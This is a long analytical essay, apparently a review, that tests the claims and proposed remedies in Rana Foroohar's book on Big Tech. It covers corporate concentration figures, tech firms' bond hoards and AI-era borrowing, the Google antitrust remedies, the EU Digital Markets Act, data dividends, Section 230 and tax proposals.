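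The two rulings against Google bear out Foroohar's view of the company's conduct but weaken her claim that courts could not act against it without a new antitrust standard. Neither ruling decides the case against Amazon, which she compares to the railways. The FTC, then chaired by Khan, sued Amazon in 2023, and a judge set the trial for February 2027.

### Ten per cent of companies, 80% of what?

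Foroohar has described a McKinsey figure on corporate concentration in two ways, and neither matches what McKinsey measured. She told Fitch that McKinsey had found 80% of "corporate wealth" in 10% of companies, and told Parramore it was 80% of "corporate value". The McKinsey Global Institute studied 5,750 of the world's largest companies, each with annual revenue above $1 billion, and found that the top 10% captured 80% of positive *economic profit*, which is the profit left after a company has covered the cost of its capital. A company that invests $100 billion, earns 15% on it and pays 9% for its capital has an economic profit of $6 billion a year. Another that earns exactly 9% has none, though it might be just as large and its shareholders just as rich. The figure therefore describes annual profits above the cost of capital among big companies. It excludes small firms, as well as big companies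 that earned less than their capital cost them.

In The Guardian's extract, the same proportions apply to offshore savings. The blogger gulzar05 (2018) reports in *Corporate cash hoards invested in bonds* that Zoltan Pozsar, then an analyst at Credit Suisse, examined about 150 S&P 500 companies with roughly $1 trillion abroad and found that 10% of them held 80% of it. Apple alone had more than $200 billion. Federal Reserve economists Smolyansky, Suarez and Tabova (2019) confirm the pattern in *U.S. Corporations' Repatriation of Offshore Profits*. They estimate that the fifteen largest holders, equal in number to 10% of Pozsar's group, had about 80% of the total.

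Both findings are real and happen to have the same numbers. Foroohar seems to have combined them in conversation, since the companies she listed for Fitch include big banks, which fit McKinsey's broad sample, and Cisco, which is prominent in Pozsar's. Neither source shows that a tenth of companies own four-fifths of corporate wealth.

### Technology companies as banks

A company is "too big to fail" if its collapse would do so much damage that a government feels obliged to rescue it. In The Guardian's extract, Foroohar says an economist at the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research first suggested to her that technology companies were a hidden financial risk. They were borrowing cheaply and buying other companies' higher-yielding bonds, sometimes in such quantities that they resembled the banks that underwrite new issues. Pozsar's report seemed to confirm this. The technology companies'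 overseas cash was mostly bonds, half of them corporate, and the companies did not have to report their holdings as banks do. Foroohar warned that if they sold the bonds, they "could topple the markets themselves".

The holdings were undoubtedly large. Crane Data reports that the Financial Times counted more than $800 billion of bonds and similar investments at thirty American companies. But the holdings were less exotic than Foroohar implies. Pozsar, quoted in MishTalk's *Trapped Funds Myth*, wrote that the offshore money was mostly in bank debt and in Treasuries lasting one to five years. His description is compatible with hers, since banks are corporations, but short-dated government and bank debt is among the safer things a company can own.

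American firms had also brought back much of their offshore holdings before the book appeared. The 2017 tax law removed the reason to keep profits abroad, and Smolyansky and colleagues found that firms repatriated $777 billion in 2018, about 78% of the total. This was a transfer on paper, and firms kept many of the bonds. Still, the fifteen largest holders sold about $115 billion of securities that year without causing a crisis. GlobalCapital's *Cook's Apple could prompt indigestion* reports that the bond market barely reacted when Apple announced another $100 billion for its shareholders, because Apple earned enough to pay without a hurried sale. The Federal Reserve's figures do support Foroohar on taxes. Share buybacks by the fifteen companies rose from $86 billion to $231 billion, while any effect on investment was hard to separate from an existing upward trend.

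A deeper problem with the comparison is that banks and Apple fund their bond purchases differently. A bank uses depositors' money and must return it on demand, so a rush of withdrawals can force it to sell bonds at a loss. Apple has no depositors. Foroohar gives it $285 billion in cash and $122 billion in debt in the WBUR excerpt, and about $210 billion and $110 billion in The Guardian. By either set of figures, Apple could have repaid its debt and had at least $100 billion left.

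The crises since 2019 bear this out. In March 2020 investors sold bonds of every kind to raise cash, and the Federal Reserve promised for the first time to buy corporate bonds. It later bought some of Apple's. The pandemic started that panic, and the largest technology companies came through it richer. Interest rates then rose sharply in 2022, as Foroohar had feared they might, and the value of existing bonds fell. Silicon Valley Bank, which had put technology start-ups' deposits into long-term bonds, failed in March 2023 after customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day. Its failure was tied to the technology industry, which Foroohar writes about, but it was a regulated bank.

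### Borrowing for AI

Some of these companies have become heavy borrowers since 2025, which makes part of her warning more relevant. Quartz reports that Oracle, Meta, Google and Amazon sold about $90 billion of bonds in the last three months of 2025, largely to build data centres for AI. According to Fortune (2025), Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's Analytics, said on LinkedIn that technology companies were borrowing more than before the dot-com crash, even after adjusting for inflation, and called the debt a "mounting potential threat" to the financial system.

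This danger differs from the one in Pozsar's report. In 2019 Foroohar worried mainly about what technology companies might do as lenders, whereas others now worry about their debts. Her more general remarks have lasted better. She wrote in the same chapter that rapid growth in debt is the best predictor of a crisis, and that the next one would probably start among companies rather than banks. But she also complained that such firms needed little physical investment and gave most of their cash to shareholders, which hardly describes companies building data centres on this scale.

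Foroohar's worry about hidden risk closely fits some of the new deals. Meta owns only 20% of its $27 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana, and Blue Owl, a private credit firm, owns the rest, according to The Straits Times' *The growing financial risks from this AI boom* (2026). Bonds lasting about 24 years pay for the building, and the debt stays off Meta's balance sheet. Meta could afford the data centre, since $27 billion is about seven weeks of its 2025 revenue. Other arrangements depend on weaker borrowers. Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels* describes separate companies set up to borrow, buy chips and rent them to an AI laboratory such as Anthropic. If the laboratory stops paying, lenders have to sell used chips, perhaps while other lenders do the same.

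A fall in share prices mostly hurts shareholders, as in 2000, but bad loans can spread losses to banks, insurers and pension funds. Schmedders (2026), in *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis*, warns that AI financing could spread losses this way. An investor may own technology shares, a property fund and some private loans, and find that all three rely on the same few companies.

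Lenders have become more nervous. Insuring the debt of the big AI spenders against default used to cost a third of the average for sound companies and now costs 80% more than that average, according to Société Générale figures cited by Coggan in *More bubble signs*. The safest data-centre bonds paid under 5% at the start of 2026 and nearly 7% by November, according to Blakeley (2026) in *The AI boom is running out of credit*. Quartz (2026) is reassured overall by the comparison with telecoms companies of the dot-com years, but makes exceptions for Oracle and for smaller firms that borrow against their chips. Oracle would need 7.4 years of operating income to repay its debt, while lenders usually want no more than 3.5 years from a sound company.

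In August 2026, Jeff Schmid, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, asked whether AI is becoming too big to fail (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Fed official is asking whether AI is becoming 'too big to fail'*). His question makes Foroohar's choice of subject look prescient, though no AI-driven financial crisis had happened by early December 2026, and the bond hoards she described would not be the cause of one. A crash might also strengthen the companies she most wants to restrain. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, expects the richest firms to absorb their failing rivals, as happened with the railways, unless regulators act first.

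## The proposed remedies and their record

Foroohar told Parramore she wanted public data banks, payment for personal data, the separation of networks from commerce, a digital bill of rights and "an FDA of technology". Reviewers say the book also proposes a tax on sales, audits of algorithms and a national commission. She has also attacked platforms' legal immunity for their users' posts. Congress has enacted none of this in the form she wanted, but courts, American states and the European Union have tried parts of it.

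### Structural separation

Foroohar's rule would require Amazon to choose between running its marketplace and selling its own goods there. Nobody would need to prove that Amazon had mistreated a seller, because it would no longer have a reason to do so.

Foroohar told Parramore that her models were the railways and the laws on bank holding companies. In 1906 Congress forbade railways to carry most goods they had produced themselves. Many railways kept their coal businesses by moving them into separate companies, and in 1909 the Supreme Court let a railway carry coal from a company in which it owned shares. A similar rule for Amazon would need to cover goods sold by companies it owns shares in, as well as goods listed under its own name.

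Shoppers could also lose out, because Amazon itself sells about two fifths of the items people buy on its site, and without it the outside sellers would have one less competitor. It is also hard to say where a platform ends. A map in Google's search results competes with other map sites, but it may be what the user was looking for.

The House of Representatives came closest to Foroohar's position. Its antitrust subcommittee, with Lina Khan on the staff, recommended separating platforms from the businesses that compete on them in 2020, after a sixteen-month investigation. The Ending Platform Monopolies Act passed the Judiciary Committee by a single vote in 2021 but never reached the full House. A milder Senate bill would have banned self-preferencing but let companies keep both businesses. Barnett (2026) notes in *Antitrust Undone* that this bill has also stalled.

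Khan's term as FTC chair, from 2021 to early 2025, showed how far an agency could get without a new law. She sued Amazon, but failed to stop Microsoft from buying the games company Activision or Meta from buying Within, which made virtual-reality fitness apps. A Texas judge struck down her ban on contracts that stop workers from joining competitors. According to Barnett, the current FTC has stopped defending that ban and apparently given up her wider rule-making, though it has kept her merger guidelines. One of her largest successes came from ordinary consumer protection law. In 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle her FTC's case over how the company signed people up for Prime and made it hard to cancel.

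### The court orders against Google

After winning its two cases against Google, the Justice Department asked the judges to break up parts of the company, and both refused. In September 2025, Judge Mehta of the US District Court for the District of Columbia let Google keep its Chrome browser and declined to ban all payments for default placement.

The US Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Wins Significant Remedies Against Google* lists what the court ordered. Google may no longer sign exclusive contracts for its search engine, Chrome or its Gemini AI app. It can still pay Apple to be the default, but only for a year at a time, and Apple must be free to offer rival products too. Google also has to share some of its search index and user data with certain competitors, and supply them with search results and advertisements while they develop their own. The data sharing could help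 competitors most, since it makes up for some of the queries they missed.

Both sides have appealed. Google argues that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that the government wants the appeals court to stop Google from sharing search revenue with Apple and others. The states say that Google can otherwise "buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026.

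Judge Brinkema decided the advertising technology case in September 2026 and refused to make Google sell its ad exchange or its ad server. According to Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, she thought that a sale would be too complex, that courts do not order sales in cases about tying products together, that the government had not found a committed buyer, and that AI might unsettle the market. Google must instead let other exchanges work with its ad server on the same terms as its own exchange. Its AdWords buying tool may not favour Google's exchange unless that serves the advertiser's goals. The order lasts six years, not the fifteen the plaintiffs wanted.

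In October the Justice Department and Google were still arguing over whether Google should have six months or twelve to open its ad exchange (Rijo, 2026, *DOJ seeks 6 months, Google 12, to open its ad exchange*). Google has also appealed. Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'* reports that publishers suing Google in New York don't want their trial to wait for the result.

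Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, complains that both judges left Google with the means it had used to break the law. He works for the Open Markets Institute, which has Foroohar on its board and filed briefs for the government, but others share his concern. According to Constantin (2026), in *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*, the European Commission thinks only a partial sale would cure the same conduct. A company that owns both sides of a market still has a motive to favour itself, and a monitor has to catch it each time it does so.

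Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* counts three attempts by American agencies so far to break up a technology giant, all of which failed. Foroohar's separation rule would therefore almost certainly need an act of Congress. The rulings don't show whether such a rule would work, because a judge has to fit the remedy to a proven offence, while Congress can regulate a whole industry.

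### Europe's Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act, which the EU passed in 2022, is the largest test of rules set in advance. The European Commission names the biggest platforms as "gatekeepers", and Barnett counts seven, five of them American. The Act bans gatekeepers from certain practices, including self-preferencing, and they cannot defend themselves by showing that users benefit. This avoids the problem of proof that Khan and Foroohar complain about, but Barnett objects that regulators will also punish conduct that helps consumers.

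Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, the European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, or 20% for a repeat offence. In April 2025 it fined Apple €500 million, about 0.15% of the company's annual revenue, for stopping app developers from steering customers to cheaper offers elsewhere. It fined Meta €200 million for making users either accept personalised advertising or pay. (Barnett gives Meta's fine in dollars, apparently by mistake.) The law tests a ban on self-preferencing and, in Meta's case, a right to refuse tracking. It does not test the separation of platforms from the businesses that compete on them, since Amazon and Google may keep their own businesses on their platforms.

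### Public data banks

Foroohar proposes putting personal data in public data banks and letting elected governments decide which companies and public bodies could use it, and on what terms. A small firm could then train a medical or traffic system without first attracting a huge number of users. But the banks would also attract thieves, and they would give governments a detailed record of their citizens, which people who fear surveillance by Google may not want either.

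She told Parramore that Toronto was doing something similar with "the Google Sidewalk project". Sidewalk Labs, owned by Google's parent company, planned a waterfront district full of sensors and proposed an independent trust to control the data. Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario, resigned as an adviser in 2018 because other companies in the district would not have had to anonymize the data they collected. Sidewalk and the public agency in charge dropped the trust in October 2019, days before Foroohar's book came out. The company abandoned the project in May 2020, blaming the economic uncertainty of the pandemic.

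Toronto's data trust was a poor model even before the project failed, because the company it was supposed to restrain had designed it. The EU's health data law of 2025 is much closer to Foroohar's idea, because public bodies will decide which researchers and companies may use patients' records, though most of those rules apply only from 2029. Judge Mehta's order that Google share data has a similar purpose, but a court set the terms and only Google's competitors can benefit.

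### The digital dividend in dollars

A government could tax what companies earn from personal data and pay the proceeds to citizens. Foroohar told Fitch that Alaska and Wyoming already do something similar with minerals. Alaska sends residents a yearly cheque ($1,000 in 2025), but Wyoming spends its fund's income on public services. The Federalist describes a version closer to Wyoming's, in which a fund would pay to retrain workers who lose their jobs to technology.

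The Irish Times' reviewer says that Foroohar cites a paper valuing Americans' data at $76 billion in 2018. The figure covers internet platforms, data brokers, credit card companies and one healthcare firm. The paper is probably Shapiro and Aneja's *Who Owns Americans' Personal Information?*, because Robert Shapiro describes a study of the same subject and year in the Washington Monthly. There he gives a figure of $56.5 billion for internet companies alone.

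For the number of adults, ITIF's *The Costs of an Unnecessarily Stringent Federal Data Privacy Law* (2019) equates $122 billion with $483 each, which implies about 253 million people. The yearly payment to each adult would be:

| Share of the value paid out | From $76 billion | From $56.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $30 | $22 |
| 50% | $150 | $112 |
| 100% | $300 | $223 |

Shapiro favours an equal split between companies and users. On the larger estimate, each adult would get $12.50 a month, which is welcome but too little to change many lives.

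Even that may be too much, because his method is generous. He takes 52% of $108.6 billion, his figure for targeted advertising, because researchers had found that advertisements shown to people who opted out of targeting earned 52% less. But $108.6 billion is almost exactly what the research firm eMarketer estimated for *all* American digital advertising in 2018, and nearly half of that was search advertising, which depends heavily on what someone has just typed. The 52% difference also arose when few people had opted out, so advertisers could easily spend their money on everyone else. If nobody could be targeted, advertisers would have to bid for untargeted space, and its price would probably rise.

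The total has grown considerably since then. American online advertising brought in about $259 billion in 2024, according to the Interactive Advertising Bureau, an industry body. Shapiro's method would give roughly $500 per adult, or $250 after an equal split.

Some critics object to treating data as property at all. Rinehart (2019) acknowledged in Senate testimony that ownership would let people sell their data and make companies bargain for it, but he doubted that the benefits would be unmixed. American Action Forum's *Hearing on Data Ownership* raises the question of whether an owner could withhold a bad debt from a credit agency. A tax avoids this problem because it doesn't require anyone to own data. The incentives are more troubling, because a data dividend would give every voter a small stake in more surveillance, just as Alaskans get more money if the oil fund grows.

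California's governor, Gavin Newsom, proposed a data dividend in February 2019, but the state never enacted one. No government has tested whether a data dividend would raise enough money to justify the effort of collecting it.

### A digital bill of rights

Foroohar wants basic civil liberties to apply online. In a passage that Porchlight's reviewer quotes, she says people should be able to see and understand how companies use their data, "as we can with credit scores today".

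The states have gone furthest in giving people control over their data. California's privacy law took effect in 2020 and lets people see their data, delete it and refuse its sale. About twenty states now have broad privacy laws, many of them weaker. Congress considered national privacy bills in 2022 and 2024 but passed neither.

A right to delete is of little use if people have to write to hundreds of companies to exercise it. Lecher (2026) reports that a new California website lets residents remove their information from hundreds of data brokers at once. However, brokers are mostly firms that people have never dealt with, and the site doesn't cover what Google or Facebook collect from their own users.

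ITIF, a Washington think tank whose funders include large technology companies, estimated that a strict national law would cost $122 billion a year. That is $483 per adult, more than the roughly $300 that Shapiro estimated each adult's data was worth. The two estimates measure different things, and both come from advocates. Still, the gap suggests that either ITIF exaggerated the costs or the data is worth more to the economy than Shapiro calculated.

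### Audits and an "FDA of technology"

Foroohar would set up a digital consumer protection bureau and require large technology companies to have their algorithms audited for discrimination. An auditor can test an algorithm by sending it pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's sex.

New York City has required audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted an audit. Employers can decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so those without a posted audit are not necessarily violating it. The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of the largest platforms, but the platforms choose and pay the auditors. Foroohar should recognize this arrangement, because banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage bonds before 2008.

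Her proposed regulator goes further. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes drug companies show that a product is safe and effective before they sell it. A similar agency might require a trial of endless scrolling on teenagers before an app could use it. But unlike an approved pill, a feed may change every week and differ for each user. Large companies could also afford the trials more easily than start-ups, which would undercut her aims on competition. An agency that only studied the effects and published its findings would avoid most of these problems.

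US senators proposed new technology regulators in 2022 and 2023, but neither bill passed. Since December 2025, Australia has barred children under 16 from holding accounts on the main social media services, a measure that does not involve product testing. American juries in the trials over addictive design have judged products years after children began using them, which is roughly the delay Foroohar hoped a regulator would prevent.

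### Taxing sales instead of profits

Foroohar proposes a global flat sales tax that would apply where a company's customers are. A company that sells advertisements in France can record much of the profit in Ireland, but doing so would not reduce what it owed under this tax. The Federalist's reviewer called the idea a pipe dream, but saw some merit in her suggestion that companies state the value of their data in their accounts.

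France and Britain have introduced national taxes of this kind, at 3% and 2%. These taxes raise money, but the companies don't always bear them. Google, for example, added a 2% fee to advertisements shown in Britain. About 140 countries agreed in 2021 to a global version, which would tax some of the largest companies' profits where their customers live, but the treaty never took effect. Canada dropped its own digital tax in 2025 under pressure from President Trump. The reviewer's scepticism seems justified so far.

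### Section 230 and "no liability"

Foroohar was wrong when she told Fitch that technology firms have "no liability for anything said or done on their websites", even for child pornography. Section 230, passed in 1996, stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of what someone else has posted. It has never protected a company from federal criminal law, from intellectual property claims, or from liability for what the company itself writes. In 2018, the year before the book appeared, Congress removed protection against some claims about sex trafficking.

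Foroohar's comparison with newspapers is stronger. The Financial Times can be sued for libel over her column, while Facebook generally cannot be sued over a user's post, even one that its algorithm has shown to millions of people. But Section 230 also protects newspapers from suits over readers' comments on their websites. If Facebook were liable for every post, it would probably delete anything that a rich person complained about. A narrower rule could make companies liable only for what they choose to promote.

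Courts have moved a little in that direction. A federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech, so Section 230 did not block a suit over a child's death. Plaintiffs in the addictive-design cases have also reached trial by challenging the design of the platforms rather than the posts on them. Congress has not changed the immunity since 2018, although a 2025 law requires platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours of a request.

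### Lobbying and an independent commission

Foroohar doubts that the industry can regulate itself, partly because it spends so much on influencing the people who would check it. According to the Irish Times' reviewer, one of her sources called this "social and intellectual capture". The reviewer also gives two figures, though neither shows quite as much as it seems to.

Google, Amazon, Facebook and Apple together reported spending about $55 million on federal lobbying in 2018, so the reviewer's figure of a record $224.6 million for Big Tech must cover a much wider industry. The reviewer also says that Google paid $850,000 in research grants to Lorrie Cranor, the FTC's chief technologist, "thus gagging the regulator". Cranor was a professor who held that post for about a year from 2016. The FTC had dropped its inquiry into Google's search results three years earlier, so the grants can't explain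 that decision, though grants may affect which questions academics study.

To get round such conflicts, Foroohar proposed a national commission on data and digital technology. She told Fitch that independent experts should study jobs, tax, security and the value of data for 12 to 18 months while the country put "a pause" on the development of its digital economy. Nobody has explained how a government would enforce that pause. Independent experts would also be hard to find if she is right that so many take the industry's money.

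A commission on AI and national security already existed when Foroohar's book came out. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired it, and its members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google. In its 2021 report, the commission urged the government to spend far more on AI to stay ahead of China. The House investigation was closer to what Foroohar had in mind and took about as long as she suggested, but its separation proposal divided the parties and did not become law.

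### Would a break-up help China?

When Mark Zuckerberg testified to Congress in 2018, a photographer captured his notes, which included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. The reasoning is that only very large firms can afford the enormous investment that AI and computing need, and that a smaller Google would have less to spend while China continued to back its own large companies.

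Foroohar told Fitch that the United States can't expect to "out-big China", because innovation in Silicon Valley has always come from small firms and companies "basically stop innovating" once they go public. She also doubts the big technology companies' patriotism, since they want more access to the Chinese market, while a defence contractor such as Raytheon could not do business there in the same way.

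The history of AI does not fully support either side. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, long after the company went public. OpenAI, then a much smaller organisation, used it to build ChatGPT, but with Microsoft's money. China's experience also complicates Zuckerberg's argument. Its government fined Alibaba $2.8 billion in 2021 for abusing its market power, and DeepSeek, a small laboratory that grew out of a hedge fund, startled American investors with its AI model in January 2025.

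By 2026 the dispute was as much about Europe as about China. Barnett argues that the United States and Europe have been a natural experiment since the late 1970s, in which America required proof of harm and produced the leading technology companies, while Europe distrusted large companies and fell behind. But Europe also has less venture capital, many languages and separate national markets, so its competition law may explain little of the gap. American judges also broke up the telephone monopoly AT&T in the 1980s, near the start of the period Barnett praises.

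President Trump has backed the companies' claim to be national champions. When the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising technology in September 2025, he threatened to retaliate with tariffs, even though his own Justice Department was asking a court to break up the same business.
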